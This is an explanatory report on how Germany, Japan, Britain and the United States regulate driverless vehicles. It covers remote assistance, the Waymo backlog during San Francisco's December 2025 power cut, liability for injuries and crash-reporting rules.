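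The new UN rules for driverless vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as Regulation No. 185, rely partly on monitoring after launch to catch such mistakes. A regulator could also require something that none of the lists above includes: that the maker release each update to a few cars first and compare them with the rest of the fleet. That would quickly reveal a common new error, such as needless braking. But a small group of cars would probably drive for years without revealing an error that leads to one serious crash in ten million miles.

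## Who watches over a vehicle with no driver?

Even a well-tested vehicle sometimes meets a situation its software cannot handle, such as a lorry blocking the lane, so driverless services employ people to help the vehicles remotely. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about this work, and all seven relied on it.

### Monitoring, assistance and remote driving

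Suppose a parked lorry blocks the invented hospital shuttle. Someone who only monitors the shuttle sees on a screen that it has stopped, and can send a colleague to the street. A person giving remote assistance confirms that the shuttle may cross the centre line, and the software steers round the lorry once it detects a gap in the traffic. A remote driver instead steers and brakes the shuttle in real time from a desk.

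Remote driving is far more sensitive to delay than remote assistance, because the driver reacts to a picture that is already slightly old. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers about four metres in that time. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American staff and 250 to its staff in the Philippines, which the report treats as a safety risk. That worry seems overstated for remote assistance, because an assistant needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer, and the software keeps monitoring the road in the meantime.

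Wrong advice is a more serious problem. Every company told the senator that its software would reject a dangerous suggestion. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Software can check whether a suggested path is physically clear, but checking the answer to a question it could not settle itself is much harder.

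Some companies also allow limited remote driving. Tesla's staff may take control as a last resort, once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training. The truck developer Aurora (2026) told the senator that nobody can steer or brake its trucks remotely.

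Germany's 2021 Act does not cover remote driving, in which a person drives the vehicle from somewhere else. A separate 2025 ordinance allows it. A remotely driven vehicle can operate without self-driving software, but it needs one driver's full attention for as long as it moves.

### Who holds the role in law

Germany's technical supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. According to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the vehicle must alert the supervisor when someone has to intervene. The ministry created the role partly to comply with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and stresses that the supervisor does not replace the driver. In principle, the vehicle's keeper does the job, but may entrust it to others whose conduct and driving records satisfy the state authority.

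The Japanese supervisor may work at a remote site or ride in the vehicle. After an accident, a remote supervisor must alert the fire service and send someone to the scene. That person can do things a remote assistant cannot, such as set out a flare or help an injured cyclist. The operator therefore needs staff near the route, which is easier for a two-kilometre service in Eiheiji than for a fleet that covers a whole city.

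California distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers and sets different standards for them. Under the final draft of the state's testing rules, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a remote driver must:

- have held the right class of licence for three years;
- have caused no injury crash in that time;
- have no conviction for drink or drug driving in the past ten years.

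A remote assistant must hold a valid licence and pass training for each type of request before handling it. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends these requirements to vehicles in commercial service.

The draft does not specify where an assistant must be licensed. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines with local licences, and the senator objects that they have never passed an American driving test. Waymo answers that it trains them in American road rules and leaves the most complex cases to a team in the United States. A foreign licence hardly matters when an assistant is checking whether a traffic light has gone dark, but it could matter for a school bus rule that the assistant never had to follow at home. The senator's report does not establish where the assistant in the school bus case was working.

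Britain will put the duty on a company, the licensed no-user-in-charge operator. Under the UK Parliament's Act, the company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. A named supervisor, as in Germany, is easier to examine and train. But the British approach is better suited to preventing a shortage of staff, because a company can decide how many people are on shift and a supervisor cannot.

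### How many vehicles per person?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest public figures. In February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant, although not all the vehicles are on the road at once. Waymo keeps its official ratio confidential, and none of the other six companies disclosed one.

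The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often the vehicles get human help, which all seven companies refused to tell the senator. One person for every 43 vehicles could be generous if each vehicle needs help once a day, but reckless if each needs it every half hour. Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen and that its software settles most of them before an assistant replies. Outsiders cannot check these claims, though they may well be true. Another company, Motional, reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This suggests that its software has learned to get round them, but these figures are shares, so the total number of interactions could have gone up or down.

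Working conditions also differ. Aurora assigns 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

### The arithmetic of a help desk

If each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 requests help once every two hours, and each request takes one person a minute, the fleet generates 500 requests and 500 minutes of work an hour. This means an average of about 8.3 people (500/60) are busy at any time.

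Nine people would be just enough if requests arrived evenly, but they don't. The table applies the standard formula for call centres, assuming that requests arrive independently and vary in length around an average of one minute.

| People on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 68 seconds |
| 10 | 49% | 18 seconds |
| 12 | 18% | 3 seconds |

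Twelve people can therefore look after 1,000 vehicles quite comfortably, or 83 vehicles each. A ratio like Waymo's is not alarming in itself.

The weak point is the assumption that vehicles request help independently of one another. If all 1,000 vehicles send a request at the same moment, 12 people need 83 minutes to answer them. A lasting disruption is worse. If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights, each vehicle might stop for help about ten minutes after its last request was answered. Twelve people answer 12 requests a minute, so only about 120 vehicles can be moving at any time. The other 880 are stopped in the street, each for more than an hour.

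Keeping nine-tenths of the fleet moving would take about 90 people, seven or eight times the normal shift. Companies are unlikely to pay that many people to sit idle on ordinary days. It would be better to make the vehicles need less help in such an event, or to get them off the road before the queue builds up.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday afternoon, which tested Waymo's remote assistance. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer before crossing.

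Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gave the company's first account. Waymo's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog and, "in some cases", added to congestion. The post did not give the number of cars that had stalled.

In January, at the request of the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it.

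The city's transport agency replied with its own records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

- **12:00 pm:** Waymo detects the first dark signals.
- **2:20 pm:** Firefighters arriving at the burning substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it.
- **3:00 pm:** Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power. Around this time, emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline.
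- **5:00 pm:** Requests for confirmation rise well above normal.
- **5:14 pm:** An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late.
- **5:55 pm:** Waymo suspends its service.
- **6:00 to 8:00 pm:** The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day.

Much of Waymo's account holds up. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company knew of 62 manual retrievals, which fits its figure of just under 4%. Some of the criticism was exaggerated. KQED and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both reported the number of stops, more than 1,500, as the number of stalled robotaxis. The 829 cars made about two stops each, and ordinary traffic jams caused some of those stops.

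Other parts are less convincing. Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. That may be true of the signals, but firefighters had already pushed one of its cars out of the way at 2:20 pm. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while SFMTA found at least four such incidents in its records and believes it missed others. The 7,000 crossings are also less impressive when compared with the number of stops. Even if only half of the stops happened at dark signals, there was about one for every nine crossings.

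The 96% figure does not measure how long the cars stood there. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its vehicles had blocked traffic or how many assistants it has per vehicle. The San Francisco agency concedes that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that it often cannot separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

The size of the backlog is also puzzling. If 70 assistants had been on duty, as in February, and had spent a minute on each request, they could have answered all 829 cars once in 12 minutes. Cars probably sent new requests at one dark junction after another, as in the calculation above. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving, suggests another cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He writes that companies often have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests once these exceed the staff available.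 He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so an assistant might have to free one car before advice to the next could help.

### Is a car that waits for an answer level 4?

Waymo insists that its software, not its staff, does the driving. For avoiding collisions this appears to be true, and neither filing attributes a crash to the backlog. But a level 4 vehicle must also reach a safe stop by itself, and in December some cars waited at junctions with failed traffic lights until a person replied. Smith says level 3 is arguably the better description of a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. He wants the SAE definition to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

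His argument is persuasive for cars that stay stopped in the lane for many minutes. But careful human drivers also pause for a few seconds to check a junction, so a time limit might distinguish these pauses from long stops better than a new definition of the level would.

Since the power cut, Waymo has introduced an alert for sudden jumps in requests about traffic lights that are out, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. Both aim to reduce the number of requests, which the arithmetic suggests is more effective than hiring more staff. They are designed for power cuts, though, and the next event that makes many cars need help at once may be an earthquake or a failure of the mobile network, in which case no advice would reach the cars.

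California's new rules address part of this. Companies must explain to the DMV how they decide how many assistants they need, but the draft sets no minimum. The 30-second limit for answering emergency crews addresses another failure during the power cut. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

Even after a quick answer, a car can keep blocking the street. Dispatchers first asked Waymo to move a car that was blocking an ambulance at 5:28 pm, and at 5:55 they called again to ask when its field team would arrive. San Francisco wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, and to test those plans in exercises. One useful exercise, on a closed track or in simulation, would be to leave most of a fleet's requests for help unanswered for ten minutes and count how many vehicles end up blocking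 a lane.

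## Who pays, and who is punished, when the vehicle does harm?

Remote assistants can help only when a vehicle requests it, and a vehicle that misreads a situation may not send a request. Suppose a driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist because its software miscalculated her speed. She breaks a leg and cannot work for three months. Her injury claim comes to €60,000, and her ruined bicycle was worth €3,000. In Germany, Japan and Britain, the law is designed to get her most of this money without proof of what went wrong in the software. In the United States, she usually has to prove a fault. In all four countries, it is hard to say who, if anyone, has committed a crime.

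### Germany: the keeper's insurer pays

In Germany the cyclist claims from the taxi's keeper, here the company that runs the fleet. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, a keeper is liable for injury and damage arising from the vehicle's operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary external event. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a fault in the automation does not normally qualify, because it is part of the risk of running the vehicle. If the cyclist had ridden through a red light, a court could reduce her award.

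Every vehicle must be insured, and she can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The insurer can therefore pay her before anyone has examined the software.

Section 12 of the Act limits this strict liability. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* lists limits for automated driving of €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property damage, twice those for ordinary driving. These limits apply to the whole event, so if a robotaxi drove into a queue at a bus stop, the victims would have to share the money. The limits do not apply to anyone who was at fault, because general tort law has none. A keeper who skipped the daily check and sent the taxi out with a dirty sensor could owe more.

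Courts would presume that a driver was at fault, but they do not presume this of a technical supervisor, so the cyclist would have to prove that the supervisor culpably neglected a duty. In this crash the software never alerted the supervisor, so there was probably no such neglect. There might have been if the supervisor had approved the turn with the cyclist in plain view. The 2021 reform requires the keeper to insure the supervisor too, so the cyclist's compensation would not depend on the supervisor's savings.

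Hacking is an exception to the keeper's liability. CMS explains that a keeper is generally liable for unauthorised use only if his or her carelessness made it possible. If a hacker had steered the taxi into the cyclist, she might have to show that the maker had neglected its cybersecurity duties.

After paying the €63,000, the insurer may try to recover it from the maker. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste found that such claims are often slow and often fail, because the insurer must prove a specific breach of duty and has limited access to the vehicle's data. It is unclear how much of this data insurers may see under data protection law. German law protects the cyclist well but does much less to make the maker pay for its own mistakes.

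### What the new product liability law changes

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even without proof that the manufacturer was careless. Germany's previous law dates from 1989, and lawyers disputed whether it covered software. A 2024 EU directive settles the question by defining software as a product.

Germany has transposed the directive. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October 2026 (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Parliament adopted the law that month, and it applies from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung 2026), sets out the changes in detail.

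Under the bill, if one company built the taxi and another supplied faulty driving software, both are liable, and the cyclist can claim the full amount from either. If the maker is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer, which would help with robotaxis from the United States or China. The companies cannot exclude this liability in an app's terms of use.

The bill also changes the date on which a court bases its judgment of whether a product was defective. Normally this is the date of sale, so a maker could argue that a later update introduced the fault. Under the bill, a maker that keeps control of its product after sale is responsible for the product's condition until that control ends. A maker has control as long as it can supply updates, which for a robotaxi usually means until the day of the crash. It is therefore liable for a harmful update and for failing to supply one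 that safety required. But the existence of a better version does not by itself make the old one defective, because makers might then hesitate to release improvements.

Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. Under the directive, a court presumes a defect if the company does not comply. It can also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

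The cyclist must still prove that the taxi was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the law requires or people are entitled to expect. The maker could argue that its fleet crashes far less often than human drivers, so the software is as safe as anyone could expect. The cyclist could reply that a safe vehicle does not steer into a cyclist it can detect. Her argument seems stronger if a careful driver would easily have avoided her, since the fleet's good average does not explain why the taxi failed at an ordinary task. Nicolas expects that courts will have to decide when a software error justifies damages.

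A maker can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Updates narrow this defence, because knowledge gained after the sale now counts against the maker. The defence could still matter for neural networks, which may contain rare faults that no practical testing would find. If courts accepted it there, people harmed by the least predictable errors would have the weakest claims against the maker.

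Under the German government's bill, KBA approval alone would not exempt the maker from liability for a defect. The maker would be exempt if a legal requirement itself caused the defect. The bill also drops the old law's ceiling of €85 million for all injuries from the same defect. With identical software in thousands of vehicles, one fault might have reached that ceiling.

The bill does not cover property used exclusively for work, so if the cyclist is a courier who uses her bicycle only for deliveries, she must claim its value from the keeper instead. The directive also applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026) corrected that date by one day. A taxi sold in November 2026 could stay under the old law for years.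 If a 2027 update caused the crash, the cyclist might argue that the update was a new product, and a court would have to decide.

### Japan: the operator must disprove liability

As City-Yuwa Partners note, Japan's Act on Securing Compensation for Automobile Accidents makes insurance compulsory. The same act presumes that whoever puts a vehicle into operation for their own benefit is liable for injuries it causes. To escape, that party must prove all three of the following:

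- that it and any driver took due care;
- that the victim or some third party was at fault;
- that the vehicle had no defect in its structure or function.

The taxi company would struggle with the second and third points, because the cyclist did nothing wrong and software that misjudges a turn looks like a functional defect. The company is therefore liable even if it maintained its vehicle perfectly. The rule predates driverless vehicles by decades, but it suits them well because it never depended entirely on a driver's mistake. In 2018 a study group at the transport ministry recommended keeping the rule for vehicles up to level 4 and helping insurers recover money from makers.

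The presumption covers only injury and death. For the €3,000 bicycle, the cyclist must rely on general tort law and prove fault. The compulsory insurance pays at most ¥1.2 million, less than €10,000, for an injury that leaves no lasting disability. The rest would have to come from the company or from additional insurance, so an operator's finances matter even where its liability is clear.

Criminal liability is less settled. A human driver who hit the cyclist could face prosecution for negligent driving, but under Japanese law nobody is driving the taxi. Prosecutors could instead use the general offence of causing injury through professional negligence. That offence applies to people, not companies, so prosecutors would have to find an engineer, manager or supervisor whose own carelessness led to the crash.

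The government has been working on this since December 2023, when it set up a group on social rules for automated vehicles. City-Yuwa Partners report that it did so because companies need to be able to predict their legal liability. The transport ministry took up some of the group's points and published an interim summary in May 2025. The summary covered safety standards, investigating accidents to prevent repeats, and compensation, but did not make criminal blame a theme.

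The ministry's priorities are defensible, because engineers who fear prosecution may tell investigators as little as possible, and a fault that investigators miss can injure someone else. But engineers may still fear prosecution as long as the criminal rules stay vague.

### Britain: the insurer pays and then looks for the culprit

Britain adopted the most explicit version of this approach in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. The cyclist does not have to prove negligence or a defect, and compensation for her injuries is not capped. Once the amount is settled, the insurer can claim it from whoever is responsible, such as the software developer. If the owner failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer still has to pay the cyclist but may then recover the money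 from the owner.

This was a bigger change in Britain than it would have been in Germany. A cyclist hit by an ordinary car in Britain has to show that the driver was negligent, but one hit by an automated vehicle does not, and so has an easier claim for the same injuries.

The rule covers only vehicles that the minister has listed under the 2018 Act or, once the 2024 Act is fully in force, has authorised. A taxi service can already get an interim passenger permit for a vehicle that is neither listed nor authorised. The cyclist might then have to rely on ordinary motor insurance and prove negligence, just when the technology is least mature. The government could avoid this by requiring equivalent insurance as a condition of each permit.

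The 2018 Act deals with compensation, and the UK Parliament's 2024 Act deals with punishment. In a private car, the user-in-charge will not be criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself, with some exceptions, but remains responsible as a driver for other matters, such as having insurance. The taxi has no user-in-charge, and a passenger asleep in the back is not criminally liable for how it drives.

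The authorised self-driving entity faces the consequences instead. The minister can consider suspending a vehicle's authorisation after a single traffic offence. The Act also provides for three civil sanctions: fines, compliance notices, which require the company to correct a problem, and redress notices, which can require it to put right the harm to someone affected.

The new crime will be to give false safety information or withhold relevant facts, and the offence will be aggravated if death or serious injury follows. Senior managers, and anyone the company has nominated as responsible for its information, can be personally liable. The taxi's developer would face regulatory sanctions if it had honestly overrated its software, but it could be prosecuted if it had known that the software misjudged cyclists and left this out of its application. This distinction is sensible because it depends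 on what people knew, which investigators can often establish from emails and test records. The danger that companies will withhold information is also real. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 partly because, according to the state, the company had withheld information about a crash.

### The United States: a lawsuit and a notice

The American cyclist has no equivalent no-fault claim, so she has to sue under state tort law. The defendant is usually the company that runs the taxi, which may also have developed the software. She can argue that the product was defective or that the company was negligent, for example because it ignored signs that the software misjudged cyclists.

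How hard this is depends on the state. In a California design-defect case, she can show that the design caused her injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In Texas, she must prove that a safer alternative design existed and was feasible. For driving software, that could mean paying an expert to explain how a different program would have handled the turn, which might cost more than the damages for her broken leg. The company may settle anyway, because a trial could expose its internal records, but she has less bargaining power than a cyclist with a guaranteed claim.

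If she does win, the company should be able to pay. California requires $5 million in insurance or other financial cover. Texas applies its ordinary motor insurance rules, which generally require at least $30,000 in cover for one injured person, though its ride-hailing rules require much more while a passenger is aboard.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, California has allowed police to issue the company a notice of noncompliance for a moving violation.

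Instead of paying a fixed fine, as with an ordinary ticket, the company must report the notice to the DMV, which can investigate and, if necessary, restrict the permit. An officer who attends the cyclist's crash could therefore put the illegal turn on record with the authority that decides whether the fleet keeps driving. The notice would not settle her lawsuit, but her lawyer would learn from it that an officer believed the taxi had broken a traffic rule.

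The DMV will need to interpret the notices carefully, because ten notices to one company might all result from the same line of code, whereas ten tickets to ten human drivers usually mean ten separate mistakes. A large fleet can also collect more notices than a small one with worse software. Notices per million miles, sorted by type of mistake, would be much more informative than the total.

### Money first, blame later

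Germany, Japan and Britain have reached similar arrangements by different routes:

| Place | Who pays the cyclist first | What she must prove for her injury | Who may bear the cost later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Keeper's insurer | The taxi's operation caused it | Maker, or a supervisor at fault |
| Japan | Operator and its insurer | The taxi's operation caused it | Maker |
| Britain (listed or authorised vehicle) | Vehicle's insurer | The taxi caused it while driving itself | Whoever was responsible |
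| California | Company she sues | Negligence, or that the design caused it | Another company in the supply chain |
| Texas | Company she sues | Negligence, or a defect and a safer design | Another company in the supply chain |

In the first three, she can find the responsible party from the number plate, and that party has insurance. The companies and their insurers have to work out whether the camera, the software or a map caused the crash. This makes sense because her rent is due long before experts finish analysing the data. An insurer also handles thousands of claims and can afford engineers, while she will probably bring only one such claim in her life.

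The American states also let companies argue among themselves about who bears the final cost. But they entitle the victim to money only after she proves that the software was at fault, which is the hardest question to settle.

### Do these rules shield the maker?

If insurers pay every victim and rarely recover the money from the maker, the maker has less reason to fix its software. Suppose a fault would injure 20 cyclists before the fleet is retired, each injury would cost €60,000, and the maker could fix the fault for €500,000. The fix would save society a net €700,000. But if insurers recover their costs in only one case in four, the maker expects to pay €300,000 for the injuries, which is less than the price of the fix.

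Many robotaxi companies run their own vehicles. Waymo, for example, develops its software and operates fleets with it, so it bears much of the cost of its mistakes through claims and insurance premiums. But when a town transport company buys five shuttles from a manufacturer, the transport company pays the premiums.

Insurers can also pursue claims that no victim would. Spending €100,000 on an expert report to recover €63,000 is pointless, but an insurer could use the same report to support 20 similar claims worth more than €1.2 million in total. If insurers cannot recover the money, they can charge higher premiums for the faulty model, so that operators prefer a safer one. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste report that lawyers expect the cost of accidents to shift gradually from keepers and insurers to manufacturers.

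These replies are reasonable, but they depend on insurers having crash data. If an insurer cannot find out why the taxi turned, it cannot recognise that 20 crashes share one cause. Giving insurers a clear right to the relevant crash data would probably help more than another liability rule, and Germany could do so without changing anything for victims.

### Should victims have to prove a defect?

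A serious argument for the American approach is that a company should not have to pay for harm that no reasonable design could have prevented, and that excessive liability could delay vehicles that would save lives. Companies also point out that courts already let victims demand documents and question engineers.

Those powers are useful in a case about a death but too expensive to use in one about a broken leg. Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed a simpler test, in which courts would judge the software as they would a human driver. The cyclist would have to show only that a careful driver would have avoided her. She could do this with a video of the junction, and nobody would need to examine the neural network.

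A company's good safety record should not exempt it from this test, just as a driver with 30 years of safe driving still has to pay when he negligently hits a cyclist. The test would not make driverless vehicles unaffordable if they are as safe as their makers believe. On Waymo's own figures, if it paid for every injury crash involving its cars, including those others caused, and human drivers caused and paid for only half of theirs, Waymo would still pay for about a third as many crashes per mile as human drivers.

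### Blame for nobody, or for the person at the desk

Criminal law has two opposite problems. If the software misjudged a turn despite careful work by everyone involved, there may be nobody to convict, although a human driver could be prosecuted for the same mistake. Alternatively, prosecutors may look for someone to charge and settle on the most junior person involved.

In the best-known case, an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators criticised the safety driver for looking away from the road and Uber for its weak safety culture. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected a real duty, but the only person convicted was the one with the least influence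 over how the company tested its cars.

A remote supervisor could end up in a similar position. Bitkom wants Germany to let a company, instead of a natural person, be the technical supervisor. It argues that this would make dividing the work and expanding fleets easier. The change could also ease some of the pressure on individual employees. But German courts cannot convict companies of crimes, and companies can only receive regulatory fines, so the change might protect the employee without making anyone else criminally responsible.

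One reply to the first problem is that in some crashes no one has committed a crime, and this is convincing when the mistake was honest. Criminal punishment is for people who behaved culpably, and convicting an engineer for an error that careful testing could not have found would be unfair and would deter few mistakes. Compensation, fines and the loss of a permit can still follow.

It is less convincing when a manager knew of the danger. German courts have long been willing to convict in such cases. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of managers who had not recalled a leather spray after customers fell ill. CMS describes criminal liability for defective products as well established, but says its application to autonomous driving is still unclear. It will be hard to prove which manager knew what, and whether acting on that knowledge would have prevented this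 particular turn.

Britain's information offence applies to a manager who hides a known fault from the regulator, but it may not apply to one who reports the fault accurately and then keeps the taxis running while engineers look for a fix. Prosecutors could have considered a corporate manslaughter charge if the cyclist had died, but she survived. A duty on a named senior manager to act on serious known dangers would cover this case and put responsibility on someone with the authority to stop the fleet.

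## How do regulators learn of crashes and failures?

A driverless vehicle records more about a crash than a witness could remember, but the company holds the data. The United States requires companies to report crashes within days and publishes much of what they send. Germany and Japan rely more on stored data that authorities can demand after a crash. Britain plans to monitor the whole fleet and have inspectors investigate individual incidents.

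### The American crash order

NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes since 2021. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, so a company cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the software switched off just before impact.

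The deadline depends on the harm:

- **Within five days of learning of the crash:** somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle had to be towed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user.
- **By the 15th of the following month:** the crash caused property damage of probably more than $1,000. Smaller damage also counts if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

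If a robotaxi clips a cyclist and bends a wheel but injures no one, the company has five days to report it. If the robotaxi scrapes a parked car and causes $400 of damage, the company can wait until the following month to report it. If another car scrapes the robotaxi while it is stationary and causes the same damage, the company doesn't have to report it.

The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story it has not checked. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

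The order also covers level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, but only for the more serious crashes.

### What the 2025 amendment relaxed

NHTSA's previous reporting rules gave companies one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a crash involving an unprotected road user, and required an update within ten days. *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026) gives the agency's reasons for dropping these requirements. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly about particularly noteworthy crashes.

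That argument is fair for ordinary crashes but weaker for the worst ones, because a company with something to hide is the least likely to call.

The amendment made other changes as well:

- Minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one no longer count if the damage is $1,000 or less.
- A tow-away alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable.
- Companies no longer have to confirm each month that they have nothing to report.
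- If several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, usually only one has to report.

NHTSA estimates that companies will now spend about 19,200 hours a year on reports, down from 31,300. In *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed that the order survived but objected that the new version no longer required some reports and did little about underreporting. NHTSA considered 14 public comments and decided in May 2026 to leave the order unchanged.

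The reporting duty lasts until April 2028. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes NHTSA's plan to turn it into a permanent rule, but the agency appears not to have proposed one by early December 2026.

### What the reports have revealed

NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year of crashes involving automated driving systems and 3,700 of crashes involving driver assistance. Its analysts can read most of them in about 15 minutes each. They look for patterns across reports, because a single minor crash rarely proves anything about the software.

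In May 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found a pattern of crashes at Avride, a company testing automated cars in Texas. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency identified 16 crashes. Only one involved an injury, which was minor, but the cars had repeatedly changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped traffic or hit objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software.

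Texas requires authorisation for commercial driverless service, but not for these cars, because they all had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Without the federal reports, each crash might have been known only to two drivers and an insurer.

Researchers use the data too. The IIHS comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, for example, started from these reports.

### What is wrong with the data

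NHTSA publishes the reports as files that anyone can download. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about several flaws.

The most serious problem is that some companies detect crashes better than others. A robotaxi company monitors its fleet constantly and usually learns of a crash at once. The maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may have no data link to the car and may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. A maker with better monitoring can therefore appear to have more crashes. The order also does not require companies to seek further details after the first report, so a company that investigates less may have less to disclose.

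Duplicates have been a smaller problem since the amendment, but two companies must still report the same crash if they have different information. NHTSA gives such reports a shared incident number, which can be missing or wrong if a company enters the vehicle's details incorrectly. In the older data, some companies confused automated driving with driver assistance.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the description of what happened. Outsiders need all three to understand why a vehicle crashed. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deaths involving driver assistance in the federal records, but the redactions limited what the public could learn about them.

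Even a full description of a crash needs careful reading. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 report in which another car hit a Waymo car from behind while it waited at a red light in Atlanta. A passenger in the Waymo car alleged a moderate injury. The crash counts in Waymo's total, although Waymo's software could hardly have prevented it.

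### California gives up counting disengagements

For years, the best-known safety figure for automated vehicles came from California. Companies with a testing permit there had to report their disengagements each year, meaning the times a safety driver took over or the system switched off because of a failure or safety concern. Journalists used these reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

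Ranking companies by disengagements was misleading. Suppose one company tests for 100,000 miles on wide suburban roads and has 10 disengagements, while another covers the same distance in central San Francisco and has 100. The second company may well have the better software. It may also have more cautious drivers, who take over whenever they are in doubt. A company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

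Companies also had discretion over which takeovers to count. They could replay an event in simulation and leave it out if they concluded that the car would have handled it. Cars with no driver aboard had no driver takeovers to report.

The 2026 rules replace the count with several narrower measures. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out these measures for testing, and companion rules cover commercial service.

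| Measure | What the company reports | During testing | In commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a driver took over because a malfunction impaired the driving, and its cause | Monthly | Quarterly, for level 3 only |
| Immobilisations | Where the vehicle stopped, for how long, and how it was moved | Monthly, if driverless | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Location, cause and force of each event | Monthly | No regular report |
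| Miles | Distance each vehicle drove itself | Monthly | Quarterly |

Companies must now report system failures regardless of what a simulation predicts, but the definition of a failure still leaves room for judgement. If the software is working normally but classifies a cyclist as a shadow, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned.

The immobilisation reports address problems like those during San Francisco's power cut. A company must state whether its vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on railway tracks or was stuck within 50 metres of another of its vehicles. If the rule had applied in December 2025, Waymo would have had to tell the state how long the 62 cars that needed retrieving had stood in the road.

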